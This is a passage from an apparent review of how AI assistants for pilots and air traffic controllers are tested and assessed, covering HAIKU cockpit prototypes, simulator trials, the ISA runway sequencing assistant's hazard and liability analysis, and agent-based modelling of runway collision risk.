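The most serious failure was in the eye tracking. The system sometimes failed to detect that a pilot was looking at the heading or at the aircraft's alignment with the runway, so the red boxes stayed on. Pilots who had neglected other instruments saw still more boxes and no longer knew where to look first, so an aid meant to support situation awareness distracted them at a critical moment.

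Five pilots are enough to find problems of this kind. If a flaw affects one user in three, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one of five will run into it. If it affects one in 50, the chance is only about 10 percent. The sample was too small to measure a benefit, and Duchevet and colleagues did not attempt a statistical analysis. The procedure they describe also has no flights without the assistant for comparison. The pilots felt better informed, but the trial does not establish whether FOCUS improved their situation awareness or lowered their workload.

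### HAIKU's re-routing assistant at three levels

HAIKU's other cockpit assistant, COMBI, helps a crew change route or choose another airport when the weather worsens. The pilot tells it to favour passenger comfort, airline profitability or her own "cognitive comfort", meaning a solution that demands less mental effort. She cannot change the safety setting, which the display shows as a grey bar fixed at 100 percent.

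In *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, Hentati, Letouze and colleagues tested the same assistant at several AI levels, which designers rarely do. Six airline pilots, who averaged just over 9,000 flight hours, used an interactive mock-up to work through a flight from Marseille to Munich in four kinds of weather, commenting aloud as they went. This method, called a cognitive walkthrough, finds interface problems early, but it doesn't test pilots while they are also flying the aircraft.

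| Version | What the assistant offers |
|---|---|
| 1B | Three routes that all favour the pilot's first priority |
| 2A | One such route for minor threats, three for others |
| 2B | Two routes, which weigh the first priority against the other two in different ways |

One of the two routes in the 2B version spreads the losses as evenly as possible over the pilot's other two priorities. The other limits those losses according to the gain on the first priority, so a small gain allows only a small loss.

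Hentati and colleagues expected decisions to improve with each level. Instead, the pilots rated the 1B version as the most useful overall, followed by 2B and then 2A, although all three scored above 5 out of 10. In interviews, they said they liked having several options. They rated 2B lowest for usability. Their trust in AI averaged 2.75 out of 5 and did not change over the session.

The pilots decided fastest with the 2A version, often because it gave them few alternatives. Hentati and colleagues suggest that some may have accepted its route just because it was offered, even if it was not the best one for them. To find out whether the faster decisions are an improvement, the researchers would need to include some poor routes and count how many the pilots accept, because speed alone does not show whether the pilots chose well.

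The result is weaker evidence against autonomy than it may seem, because in all three versions the new flight plan goes into the flight computer only when the pilot asks for it. The versions differ mainly in how many routes they offer and how they choose them, and much less in how much authority the assistant has. A fairer test of level 2B would let the assistant change the route by itself while the pilot supervises. The trial is still useful on the narrower question of whether pilots want a choice of routes, which all six did.

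After the mock-ups, the team moved on to human-in-the-loop simulations. *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance* (dos Reis, Villani and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team was using these simulations, alongside a hazard analysis, to explore different ways of dividing roles. The team planned to test the final concept in a high-fidelity simulator.

### The urban coordinator and the readiness of the prototypes

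HAIKU's most autonomous concept, at level 3A, manages drones and air taxis over a city while a human coordinator oversees it. It was also the least developed in the project's first phase. According to *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, published by CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, HAIKU had held a first validation session and drawn a first interface for every use case by February 2024. It had documented the system architecture of the startle assistant, but not yet of the re-routing assistant or the urban concept.

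The readiness levels below are estimates based on Kirwan's stages of design, applied to each assistant as it stood in the work just described. CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety* also places the startle assistant among the project's low-readiness cases.

| HAIKU prototype | AI level | Estimated readiness | State of the prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startle assistant (FOCUS) | 1B | 3–4 | Ran in an A320 simulator, with a person detecting startle |
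| Re-routing assistant (COMBI) | 2A/2B, with a 1B version | About 3 | Interactive mock-up |
| Urban coordinator | 3A | About 2 | Concept and first interface |

For comparison, Stroeve and colleagues put the project's runway sequencing assistant at level 5 to 6. There is the least evidence on the urban coordinator, which would give people the least control. This is partly unavoidable, because researchers can show a pilot three routes with a mock-up, but to test how a person supervises an autonomous system they need something that behaves like one, even if it is an experimenter playing the AI.

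Participants are also harder to find for simulations of dense drone traffic over a city, because hardly anyone has managed it yet, whereas pilots and controllers can compare a new assistant with a job they know well. A one-hour simulation with an alert in the middle would leave out the long quiet period that makes a level 3A role difficult.

### Larger trials: JARVIS, SafeTeam and a Learjet

The European project JARVIS has tested a cockpit assistant, AIR-DA, with more pilots and a clear baseline. Collins Aerospace developed the assistant with Boeing. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* reports that 21 commercial pilots took part at the German Aerospace Centre in September and October 2025. Each pilot flew three phases of flight in a simulator, once with the assistant and once without.

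During taxiing and take-off, AIR-DA followed the radio exchange with air traffic control and helped the pilot keep track of instructions and clearances. In cruise, it supported the pilot's situation awareness and decisions. Towards the end of the flight, it helped prepare the arrival and landing. Eye trackers recorded how pilots divided their attention, and the researchers noted their strategic decisions, workload and situation awareness. They also wanted to know how much pilots need to be told about the AI to trust it.

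The team was still evaluating the data when CORDIS described the trial, so only the design can be judged here. Because every pilot flew with and without the assistant, differences in skill between pilots matter less. In a simple test that counts only how many pilots did better with the assistant, at least 16 of the 21 would have to improve for statistical significance at the 5 percent level. The trial can detect a benefit that most pilots share, but may miss one that helps only a few. Splitting the results by phase of flight is also worthwhile, because an assistant that helps at cruising altitude may distract pilots on the ground.

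SafeTeam, which produced a measurement guide for assessing such trials, also built its own assistants. One warns pilots of an unstable approach, in which the aircraft's speed, path or configuration is outside the limits for a safe landing and the crew should normally go around. CORDIS's *Safe Transition to Digital Assistants for Aviation* describes a plan to test it with several crews in a research cockpit at the Technical University of Munich. Engineers can easily change the cockpit's displays and scenarios, which suits the plan to adjust the assistant and its interface based on the results. The trials had not yet taken place at the end of 2023.

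Approaches close to the limit are the difficult cases for this kind of alert. A crew that always goes around when the alarm sounds will abandon some landings that would have been safe. A good trial would include approaches that look unstable but soon stabilize, and would count both unnecessary go-arounds and failures to go around when necessary.

Researchers can also use a simulator to prepare for a trial in a real aircraft. Stanford University (2026) describes an AI assistant that researchers first tested in a moving simulator, where they could stage rare and cascading failures that would be too dangerous in flight. Then 24 pilots from a test pilot school flew a Learjet through two scenarios, once with the assistant and once without. Real flight adds motion, noise and consequences. The researchers designed the trial to measure workload, decision-making and how well pilots diagnosed confusing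 failures. Test pilots are unusually skilled at diagnosing faults, so an airline crew might gain more from the assistant, or be less likely to notice when it is wrong.

### When the automation misleads the user

Most of these trials tested a helpful assistant in a difficult situation. The Learjet trial concerned equipment failures in the aircraft, similar to the valve that did not close in the nuclear experiment. COMBI's routes were always safe by design. The published accounts of CODA and AIR-DA mention no deliberately wrong output. The assistant in the FOCUS trial did mislead pilots, but only because its eye tracking failed unexpectedly.

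*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* describes a trial in Toulouse that aimed to measure the human performance envelope of professional controllers and included planted errors. Twenty controllers took part, and the researchers could use the data from 17. Each handled dense en-route traffic for 24 minutes, with more than 15 aircraft on average and up to three conflicts at a time.

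For the first eight minutes, the controllers had advanced tools. One solved conflicts by slightly changing an aircraft's speed, and marked the aircraft with a clock symbol. Others listed upcoming conflicts or flagged aircraft that had strayed from their planned path. For the next eight minutes, the controllers worked with only ordinary equipment. Then the tools came back with faults. The conflict solver now marked aircraft as dealt with when it had done nothing, and another tool showed conflicts that made no sense.

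The false clock symbol is a good model of the error that matters most at level 2B, because the controller sees a reassuring sign while the two aircraft continue to converge. However, the faulty phase always came last, after 16 minutes of heavy traffic, so fatigue may have contributed to any drop in performance. The controllers had also just worked without the tools, which probably made them more alert than they would be after hours of smooth automation. The tools may not have used AI, so their faults may have been easier to recognise than the plausible errors of a trained model.

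The researchers derived measures of workload, attention, stress, vigilance and effort from brain activity, then estimated how strongly each one influenced the others over time. The five measures were more closely connected, and the envelope was larger, in the best periods than in the worst.

To measure performance, the controllers were prompted every minute by an on-screen window to rate their satisfaction with their handling of the traffic from 1 to 5. An expert observer rated them on the same scale. The performance index was *P* = (*E*/*S*) × (1/*t*), where *E* is the expert's rating, *S* is the controller's own rating and *t* is the time the controller took to answer.

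The ratio was meant to correct for people who overrate or underrate themselves, but it can give a higher score to much poorer work. For example, two controllers each answer in two seconds. The first controller and the expert both rate her work at 4, so her index is 0.5. The expert rates the second controller's work at only 2, but the controller rates it at 1, so her index is 1.0. The envelope correlated strongly with this index, but that is weaker support for the envelope than would be a correlation with the expert's rating alone, or with the number of conflicts the controller resolved in time.

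The most useful result from such a trial for assessing an AI assistant would be the share of falsely marked conflicts that controllers noticed, and how much time they had left when they did. But with as few participants as in Madrid, this share would be very uncertain.

### What a few days in a simulator leave out

These trials are useful because experts do something close to their real work. A controller with too many aircraft on her screen decides for herself which task to postpone, and she may use the assistant in ways its designers did not foresee. Researchers can also give several controllers the same conflict at the same moment, which is impossible in live traffic. Some problems, such as the effort of monitoring the AI's flights in Madrid, appear only when people have to do the whole task at once.

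Novelty can make an assistant look better or worse than it is. Volunteers may be curious about the assistant and may rate it generously because they want the project to succeed, and they know that someone is watching. But they are also slow with an unfamiliar display and may check the assistant more than they would after a year. The lack of an effect on workload in CODA's trial could therefore reflect a short learning period or be an early sign of a lasting drawback.

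Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by testing the same people over several sessions. The extra effort should fall from session to session if it came from learning, but persist if it came from monitoring, unless controllers stopped checking. Researchers could detect that lapse by planting errors.

None of these trials could measure the gradual loss of skills. The controllers in Madrid had been solving conflicts by hand until the week they arrived. Researchers would need to study controllers who have used such an assistant for years, but no control room has one yet.

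## Design reviews and hazard analysis: the runway sequencing assistant at Alicante

A design team can find some faults in an AI assistant without a full simulator trial by going through the design step by step with its future users. The Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), which the HAIKU project built for the control tower at Alicante in Spain, is a useful case because Stroeve and colleagues describe its assessment from start to finish. The assessment combined six desk-based methods with a simulator trial.

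They chose ISA from HAIKU's six prototypes partly for its maturity and partly for practical reasons. The re-routing assistant, by then at technology readiness level 4, involved commercial secrets. The startle assistant, at level 5, is meant for a pilot flying alone, which is not yet standard practice. ISA has not gone into service at Alicante.

### How ISA works

Alicante is Spain's busiest airport with a single runway, so its tower controllers have to fit take-offs between landings. At 40 movements an hour, the peak traffic in the simulator trial, an aircraft uses the runway every 90 seconds on average. ISA suggests an order for the next three aircraft at most. It works in four steps:

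1. A machine learning model predicts how many seconds remain until each arriving aircraft lands, based on its characteristics, position and speed. The developers trained one model for each runway direction, using about 1,000 hours of training simulations with roughly 10,000 landings and 10,000 take-offs.
2. An optimiser combines these predictions with departure gates, taxi times, assigned take-off times and the turbulence each aircraft leaves behind it. It then calculates the best order and a runway time for each aircraft. This step uses conventional mathematical programming.
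3. Another module writes explanations of the order. The design has six levels of detail, from a headline for a busy controller to an account for a data scientist, but the team did not pursue the two deepest.
4. The controller's display shows each aircraft's place in the order on its electronic flight strip, the on-screen label with the details of a flight.

The trained model supplies only the landing times. If one of them is 30 seconds off, the optimiser will find a good order for the wrong set of times, and the display doesn't show how certain that order is.

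In the developers' example, a first aircraft is due to land, a second to take off and a third to land. The third approaches too fast to leave enough time for the take-off, so ISA moves it up to second place. The numbers on the strips blink, a magenta box highlights the change, and a short text gives the aircraft's speed as the reason.

The controller accepts or rejects the new order through her normal work. To accept it, she clears the aircraft in that order. To reject it, she clicks on the departing flight and clears it for take-off by radio, and ISA restores the old order. If she does nothing, the blinking stops after ten seconds and the new order stays on the display.

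Stroeve and colleagues place ISA at EASA's level 2A. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, this is because ISA implements a change to the runway sequence if the controller does nothing. But only the order on the screen changes, and no aircraft moves until the controller speaks to the pilot. ISA is therefore close to level 1B, where the assistant supports a choice that the human makes and carries out. Level 2A is still the safer classification, because controllers who look away may come back to an order different from the one they remember.

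### Ten areas, seven steps and three verdicts

Stroeve and colleagues applied to ISA a framework from HUCAN, a SESAR project on how to approve highly automated systems. Before the assessment, assessors determine the AI level and readiness levels, pick the relevant objectives from EASA's guidance and choose among ten key performance areas.

| Key performance area | What the assessors judge |
|---|---|
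| Safety | The risk of accidents in the whole operation, in normal conditions and after failures |
| Resilience | Whether the operation can adjust to expected and unexpected disturbances |
| Security | Protection against attacks, such as tampering with training data |
| Human factors | How well people and the AI work together |
| Accountability | Whether the organisation identifies and documents risks so that outsiders can check them |
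| Responsibility | Whether every decision can be traced to a person or organisation in charge |
| Liability | Who answers in law if something goes wrong |
| Efficiency | Costs and benefits, such as punctuality and the number of flights handled |
| Societal sustainability | Fairness, privacy and meaningful work |
| Environmental sustainability | Effects of the flights and of the AI's own supply chain |

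The assessment itself has seven steps:

1. Set the objectives, the scope and the criteria for each area.
2. Describe the sociotechnical system, including any assumptions about it.
3. List the conditions that can vary, from ordinary differences in reaction time to rare failures.
4. Build critical scenarios from these conditions.
5. Assess each area in those scenarios.
6. Combine the results and show how uncertain they are.
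7. If the uncertainty is too great for a verdict, improve the data or methods and return to step 5.

The assessors judge each area to be acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. If the evidence doesn't settle which verdict is right, they record all that remain possible. A design goes back to the designers if any area is clearly unacceptable or if too many are only tolerable. Stroeve and colleagues don't say how many is too many, so the assessors have to decide.

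If the design passes, the assessors' assumptions can become requirements. For example, if they assumed a certain failure rate for a communication link, the link in the next version must not fail more often than that.

For ISA, Stroeve and colleagues covered seven areas and compared each with current operations instead of setting absolute limits. They left out security and both kinds of sustainability, although they describe security as probably the area where new assessment methods are most urgently needed.

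### A distracted controller and a changed sequence

ISA may have to operate with slow pilots, unusual winds, military aircraft with odd speed profiles, a change of shift or a blocked radio channel. Stroeve and colleagues built two critical scenarios from such conditions. In the first, an arriving aircraft is first in the sequence and a departing aircraft is waiting at the runway entrance. The table matches each event to the human, AI and system factors involved.

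| What happens | Factor |
|---|---|
| ISA calculates that the departure can go first. The predicted landing time may be wrong, for instance because the wind differs from the training data | AI: reliability |
| The display gives no sign of how certain the prediction is | AI: stated confidence |
| Something near the runway distracts the controller, and she misses the change | Human: situation awareness |
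| The blinking stops after ten seconds, and the new order stays | System: interface |
| She turns back, is briefly confused, and clears the departure because the display shows it first | Human: overreliance |
| The arriving aircraft is now close to the runway | System: time available |
| Its crew see the danger and go around | System: other safety barriers |

Invented figures show how these factors combine. Suppose ISA predicts that the arriving aircraft will reach the runway in 150 seconds, and the departing aircraft needs 80 seconds after clearance to leave the runway. The controller clears the departing aircraft 10 seconds after the change or, if she has been distracted, 50 seconds after it.

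| Controller clears the departure | Arrival takes 150 seconds, as predicted | Arrival takes only 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 seconds | 60 seconds to spare | 30 seconds to spare |
| After 50 seconds | 20 seconds to spare | 10 seconds too late |

The prediction error and the distraction together use up the gap, though neither does so alone. An error of 30 seconds might pass a test of the prediction model, and a delay of 40 seconds might pass a test of the controller with perfect predictions. Only an assessment of both together would show the problem. A longer distraction would be enough by itself, because a clearance given after more than 70 seconds comes too late even if the prediction is right.

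The go-around is a normal manoeuvre and prevents the collision, but only if someone recognises the danger in time. The scenario also raises a legal question, because the controller gave the clearance herself, even though the order on her display changed while she was looking elsewhere.

In the second scenario, the departure is first in the sequence and ISA proposes to let the arriving aircraft land before it. The controller disagrees and clears the departure. The arriving aircraft may have to go around if ISA was right, but if its prediction was wrong, she has saved the departing flight an unnecessary delay. The rate at which controllers reject ISA's advice is therefore not enough to show whether they were right to reject it.

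### What the methods cost

The simulator trial took far more work than everything else combined.

| Method | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety scanning | 1 day, 2 people | Topics that need attention |
| User requirements analysis | 5 days, 10 people | Division of roles, first display requirements |
| Task analysis | 2 days, 4 people | Timeline of what the controller and ISA do |
| HAZOP | 1 day, 6 or 7 people | Hazards and possible safeguards |
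| HAIQU review | 1 day, 6 people | Human factors requirements met and not met |
| Simulator sessions | 90 days, 8 people | Tested and new requirements |
| Responsibility and liability analysis | 1 day, 2 people | Gaps in the organisation's arrangements |

If everyone worked full time on the days listed, the six desk-based methods took about 75 person-days and the simulator trial took about 720, including preparation and analysis. A team could therefore repeat all the desk-based work several times in the person-days that one trial took.

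### Early questions: scanning, users and tasks

Safety scanning consists of 108 questions about 22 basic criteria for safe operations, covering regulation, safety management, day-to-day operation and technical design. One expert, helped by a moderator, answered them for ISA in under two hours. Each answer was "yes", "partially" or "no", with a written reason.

Nearly every operational topic needed attention. Nobody had yet analysed how ISA would handle a hijack or an aircraft declaring a fuel emergency. Controllers would need some understanding of AI, and the expert wanted their training to include examples of its errors. Another risk identified in the answers was that controllers would stop checking ISA because it is usually right.

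Many of the questions are about whether the new system changes something, such as procedures or staffing, so any substantial innovation will produce a long list of topics. Stroeve and colleagues accept that scanning cannot show whether a design is acceptable. It is still worth the two hours it takes, because it can prevent a team from forgetting a subject for years.

In focus groups for the user requirements analysis, controllers and supervisors decided that the controller makes the runway decisions and that emergencies take priority over ISA's suggestions. The team then showed controllers still images of the display during heavy traffic, bad weather and emergencies, which led to requirements for colours, message length and speed of interaction.

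For the task analysis, human factors specialists drew up a timeline with the help of controllers, data scientists and the interface designer. At each moment, it records what is really happening, what the controller probably believes and what ISA has calculated. In the example of the fast aircraft, ISA already has the data that require a new order, but the controller does not yet know about the problem. Ten seconds later, the display has alerted her and she is waiting for the new order. The timeline was mainly used to prepare for the hazard analyses, which looked for moments when the three records differ.

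Kirwan and colleagues used it with SHELL, an older model that examines procedures, equipment, environment and people in turn. In one case, the connection between ISA and the display failed, so the screen kept showing an outdated order. In another, unannounced aircraft from a flying school appeared on the radar without electronic strips, and the controller had to create the strips and fit the aircraft in by hand. In a third, a shift change took place during a resequencing, and the suggested remedy was to add a short briefing about ISA to the handover checklist.

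### HAZOP: searching for hazards with guidewords

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, originated in the chemical industry. A group applies guidewords such as "not done", "other than", "more than" and "too late" to each step of a process. For every deviation, the group records causes, consequences, existing safeguards and possible new ones. The fixed list helps people consider failures they might not think of in an open discussion.

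The ISA session took place in Madrid between the first and second simulator trials. A chair and a secretary worked with ISA's product owner, who was also a tower supervisor, and three tower controllers who had used ISA in the first trial. They covered normal use, a shift handover and a go-around.

For the fast aircraft, "not done" meant that ISA failed to detect it. The group did not consider this a safety problem because the controller would rearrange the traffic herself, though perhaps a little late if she relied on ISA. "Other than" meant a false alarm, in which ISA changed the order without good reason. The group thought this more serious because it could create a dangerous order and reduce controllers' and pilots' trust.

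The ranking is plausible for controllers who still watch every approach closely, but less certain for those who have used ISA for a year, since people who depend on alerts tend to miss what the system misses. The group's record lists an unsafe landing sequence as a possible consequence of the missed aircraft, which does not fit well with its view that safety would be unaffected.

The group recommended training controllers to spot false alarms. It also recommended considering a short delay before each resequencing and a function for accepting or rejecting it. The group discussed limiting each change to three strips so that one new order would not trigger a series of others. The controllers suggested using ISA only some of the time, to keep up their skills.

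By the end of the discussion, the controllers and the product owner felt they could compensate for ISA's failures and were more confident in it. They had only talked about the failures and had not had to detect any, so their confidence does not show that they could compensate for them. No data scientists took part, so the group considered what the controller would see if ISA was wrong but not how errors arise in its data or calculations.

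### HAIQU: 95 requirements in one day

HAIQU (Human–AI Teaming Questionnaire) is a web application for reviewing a design against human factors requirements. It contains 180 requirements in Kirwan's eight areas, 15 more than the set he published in 2025, and selects those that suit the design's maturity and AI level. Of these, 95 applied to ISA. The design team answered them in a one-day session with human factors specialists after the first simulator trial. They left training and organisational readiness for later.

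ISA met most of the example requirements that Stroeve and colleagues list, and they judge its compliance generally good. But the review found that ISA gave no estimate of its uncertainty and did not show controllers which data it had ignored. The team agreed that future versions could add both to the explanations. The team had left out the trade-offs behind each sequence because reading about them would distract a busy controller, but thought that the more detailed explanations could include them.

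Designers' answers are weak evidence about how a display works in use. The team answered that ISA could point out a controller's mistakes, because the strips would blink and show an exclamation mark if she did something strange. But controllers in the later simulator sessions asked the team to clarify what these signals meant. The strips might also blink when the controller is right and ISA is wrong, since ISA can only compare her decision with its own calculation.

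An earlier version of the review has a similar gap. Asked whether alerts attracted the user's attention, the team replied that the alert was "pretty clear". But in another answer, it noted that some participants in the first trial had missed the arrows marking a changed order, as Kirwan and colleagues report. After the second trial, controllers still wanted the changes made more prominent.

HAIKU's cockpit teams also worked through Kirwan's requirements. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, the startle assistant's team considered using sound to guide the pilot's attention, helping the pilot keep an overview during an emergency, and adapting the assistant to individual pilots. It also decided to consider a HAZOP. For the re-routing assistant, the review mainly helped to refine roles and sense-making. Later trials would need to test whether such changes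 help pilots.

### Eight controllers in the tower simulator

In spring 2025, eight tower controllers with 3 to 17 years of experience tried ISA one at a time in a full training simulator of the Alicante tower. After training, each worked through a long scenario with a busy period and could choose whether to use ISA, which ran on a laptop. Each then had an interview based on EASA's guidance for human-AI teams.

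In one objective of its guidance, EASA asks developers to define when explanations will be available, taking into account how urgent the situation is. For ISA, this became a requirement to explain sequence changes with as little delay as possible. The controllers found the timing mostly appropriate, but some wanted more time to react. The list of improvements therefore included earlier explanations and faster recalculation.

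The controllers valued ISA most as an extra safety net that warned them of possible conflicts. They liked the explanations and agreed that it adapted well when they changed the order themselves. Some found it too cautious to do much for efficiency, although one of its purposes was to help handle more traffic safely. The controllers asked for shorter texts in busy periods and sounds for critical warnings.

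Stroeve and colleagues' published results are mainly the controllers' opinions. Their criteria compare ISA with current operations, but they report no counts of go-arounds or aircraft handled with and without it. Using ISA was optional, so the controllers may have used it only when it suited them. This resembles real work but makes it harder to separate ISA's effect from the controller's skill.

The trial did not test whether controllers would notice a wrong sequence. The HAZOP group had recommended such a test beforehand, for a later trial or for training, and Stroeve and colleagues repeat the recommendation in their list of improvements. A simple first test could give each controller one unannounced wrong sequence during an otherwise normal session. But even if all eight controllers noticed it, the true miss rate could be as high as 31 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

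### Who answers for a wrong sequence

A human factors and safety expert interviewed a director of the air traffic company that was helping to develop ISA to examine accountability and responsibility. The 40 questions centred on an imagined incident some time after ISA had entered service. In this scenario, two aircraft had nearly collided on the runway while ISA was in use, and the national media had reported it.

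The director described existing arrangements that could include AI. Managers sign a statement of their accountabilities every year. After an incident, the safety director would lead the response, and the company would relieve the controller, suspend ISA and store its logs. New training data would have to pass checks, including simulation. When the expert asked what most needed research, the director named ways to prevent controllers from losing their skills.

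These answers were plans, because the company does not use AI in its operations. In a real assessment, the interviewer would ask for documents such as risk assessments, crisis plans and training records. The exercise still helped the director see gaps. For example, the company had not defined what ISA's developers would be responsible for or how it would monitor risks once ISA was in use.

The liability analysis covers four kinds of accident. In the first, ISA makes a serious error that the controller cannot override. In the second, she makes a serious error without using ISA. Stroeve and colleagues expect courts to find these two comparatively straightforward. In the third and fourth, which make up Kirwan's double bind, she follows wrong advice or rejects good advice. These cases are harder. At level 2A she has full authority, so she could be liable in both.

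They argue that this would often be unfair. If ISA is nearly always right, people will come to rely on it, especially if the airport uses it to handle more traffic. Under "just culture", the aviation principle that people should not be punished for honest mistakes, it matters whether another controller would probably have done the same. A confusing display, a misleading explanation or training that never included an ISA error would also count in her favour.

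Stroeve and colleagues call this analysis speculative and suggest trying out such cases in mock legal proceedings before a real accident happens. That seems sensible, because a court would apply national law and might give just culture less weight than the industry does.

### The verdicts at two stages of design

Stroeve and colleagues rated ISA at two stages. The first prototype was at level 4 for both technology and human readiness. The second completed level 5 and went through a trial suitable for level 6, but did not reach that level because the trial led to further changes.

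| Area | First prototype | Second prototype | Main reasons at the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Any verdict possible | Tolerable or acceptable | Useful safety net, but controllers may miss ISA's errors |
| Human factors | Any verdict possible | Tolerable or acceptable | Clear explanations, but some came late, and overreliance is possible |
| Resilience | Any verdict possible | Tolerable or acceptable | Early warning of conflicts, but landing times learned only from simulations |
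| Accountability | Any verdict possible | Tolerable or acceptable | Safety plan exists, but no method for monitoring ISA's risks |
| Responsibility | Any verdict possible | Any verdict possible | Clear reporting lines, but developers' role undefined |
| Liability | Not assessed | Unacceptable or tolerable | Controller may be liable after following wrong advice |
| Efficiency | Not assessed | Apparently tolerable | ISA is cautious and ignores individual working styles |

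Showing several possible verdicts is better than giving a single score because readers can see that the safety verdict became more certain while the responsibility verdict did not. They can also see that better software alone would not make ISA ready for use, since some of the remaining problems concern contracts, job descriptions and law.

However, the safety verdict may be too favourable. Stroeve and colleagues no longer consider "unacceptable" a possible verdict, yet they note that a controller might miss a sequencing error, which could contribute to an aircraft entering the runway at the wrong time. The extra information at the second stage came largely from people who found ISA helpful when it worked. Without evidence on how often controllers would miss sequencing errors, keeping all three verdicts open would have been more cautious.

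The design and management teams accepted all the suggested improvements that the paper gives as examples, including an indicator of ISA's level of certainty, a landing-time model developed with data from real operations, and regular work without ISA to keep controllers' skills fresh. Stroeve and colleagues also propose testing the model on abnormal winds and military aircraft, and using agent-based simulation to estimate the risk on the runway.

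Looking at several areas together helps reviewers judge such changes. Some controllers wanted ISA to match their own style, which could improve efficiency. But if a controller had set ISA to leave smaller gaps and an accident followed, she and her employer might face greater legal risk. Colleagues who took over her position would also have to work with her idea of a safe gap.

### How much depends on judgement

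In one day, the HAZOP group produced a list of failures and safeguards that the team could use before its next expensive trial. Several methods also independently indicated that controllers might not notice when ISA was wrong.

The results depend heavily on who takes part. People from the teams or the company developing ISA supplied answers in the task analysis, the HAZOP, the HAIQU review and the interview on responsibility. They know the design best, which helps them look for problems, but they also have reasons to think well of it. Assessors who need a verdict on safety should add reviewers with no stake in the product, and have two groups work separately to see whether they find the same hazards.

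The assessors were not independent of the methods either. Everdij helped write the questions for safety scanning, and Kirwan wrote the requirements behind HAIQU. The framework came from HUCAN, and the case came from HAIKU, which Kirwan worked for. Stroeve and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared their framework with any other way of assessing a design. The case shows that a team can carry out the process and get useful suggestions from it, but it does not show that another process would have missed those suggestions.

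The framework also excludes systems that keep learning during operation, and Stroeve and colleagues have not studied generative AI, which produces new text or other content. The exclusion of learning systems could soon affect ISA. The early focus groups wanted ISA to learn continuously from controllers' feedback, and the simulator trial led to the conclusion that it would have to learn each controller's way of working to become more efficient. If it learned while in service, its behaviour could change after every assessment, and the verdicts on the second prototype would no longer apply.

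## Modelling the safety of the whole operation

In the simulator trial, eight controllers gave their opinions of ISA, but no trial could measure how often a wrong sequence would end in a collision, because accidents are too rare. Prinzel, Krois and colleagues report in *The Adaptable and Resilient Safety System* that the worldwide accident rate in 2022 was 1.21 per million flights. Scheduled airlines in the United States had seven major accidents between 2010 and 2021, or 0.032 per million flight hours.

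If no accident happens in *N* hours, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3/*N* per hour at the 95 percent confidence level. Researchers would need about 94 million hours without an accident to show by trials alone that an assistant keeps the rate below 0.032 per million hours, which would take one simulator running day and night more than 10,000 years.

Planting errors in a trial lets researchers measure how many wrong clearances controllers miss without waiting for errors to occur naturally. But a trial can't show how often the assistant will produce a wrong clearance in service, or how often the crew and the conflict alert will then fail as well. Analysts have to calculate or simulate how likely that whole chain of failures is.

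### How a simulation produces a risk figure

In agent-based modelling, analysts write a computer program in which each person and machine is a separate "agent" with its own information and behaviour. Monte Carlo simulation means running the program many times with randomly drawn values. For a runway operation, the work goes roughly like this:

1. The analysts choose a situation that could lead to an accident and list the agents involved, such as two pilots, a controller, the radar and the radio.
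2. They describe how each agent normally behaves and how it can fail. The simulated controller looks at the runway at irregular intervals and takes a varying time to react. The radio may be blocked.
3. They give each human agent a picture of the situation, which can be wrong. A pilot may believe that the taxiway ahead doesn't cross a runway.
4. The computer draws a value for everything that varies and plays out one encounter.
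5. It repeats this, perhaps a million times, and counts the collisions. Their share of the runs is the risk per encounter. Multiplying it by the number of such encounters in a year gives the yearly risk.
6. The analysts change one input at a time to see which ones move the result.
7. They list the ways in which the model differs from reality and estimate how much each could matter. Stroeve, van Doorn and Bakker evaluated the uncertainty of their results in this way for a planned taxiing procedure.

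Starting a simulation from a dangerous situation makes it practical to study rare events. If one flight in a million gets into the situation and one in 5,000 of those collides, a simulation of ordinary flights would need five billion flights to produce one collision on average, while a simulation that starts from the situation would need 5,000.

A fault tree contains only the chains of failure that analysts thought of. In an agent-based model, a collision can also result from unlucky timing, even when every component works. *Systemic accident risk assessment in air traffic by Monte Carlo simulation* (2009) therefore treats accidents as "emergent phenomena" that arise from variability and interaction.

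### A crew that doesn't know it is crossing a runway

In *Agent-based modeling and simulation of emergent behavior in air transportation* (2013), Bouarfa, Blom and colleagues simulated a taxiing aircraft that crosses a runway by mistake, in good visibility, while another aircraft is taking off. Both pilots and the controller look out at random moments. An alerting system warns the controller if the taxiing aircraft passes a lit stop bar or enters the runway in front of the other aircraft, and the controller then has to warn the pilots by radio.

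The researchers switched the four safeguards on and off in every possible combination, which gave 16 cases, and ran each case a million times. About one mistaken crossing in 5,900 ended in a collision when all four safeguards were working, compared with about one in ten when none were.

The benefit of the alerts depended on who else was watching.

| Who is watching the traffic | Factor by which alerts reduce the collision risk |
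|---|---|
| Both pilots and the controller | 1.1 |
| Taxiing pilot and controller | 6.5 |
| Taxiing pilot only | 46 |
| Controller only | 1.9 |
| Nobody | 4.2 |

The alerts add almost nothing when everyone is watching, because someone has usually seen the danger already. If the taxiing pilot isn't watching, the alerts often come too late, because by the time the controller has noticed the alert, understood it and called, the aircraft may be on the runway.

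Bouarfa and colleagues report that earlier simulations of the same operation, including some with real people, had not shown how little the alerts help. But their summary that alerts "do not really reduce the safety risk" is too strong, because the alerts help a great deal when only the taxiing pilot is watching. The figures also apply only after the crew has made its mistake. The model assumes that a person watches either normally or not at all, although real inattention lies somewhere in between.

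An AI assistant that warns a tower controller has the same weakness as these alerts, because the controller has to relay the warning to the pilot, who can brake. Sending the warning straight to the cockpit may improve safety more than making it faster or more accurate.

### When pilots ignore a collision warning

Airliners carry a system that tells the crew to climb or descend when a collision may be less than a minute away. The current one, TCAS II, follows fixed rules. For its intended successor, ACAS Xa, engineers worked out the best advice for each situation in advance, using an optimisation method related to reinforcement learning. Stroeve (2023) compared the two systems in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*.

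He generated sets of 50,000 encounters and ran each encounter 20 times with different sensor errors and, in some versions, different pilot reactions. A million runs took three to seven hours on a desktop computer. The table shows near-collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Without a warning system, every one of these encounters would have ended in a near-collision.

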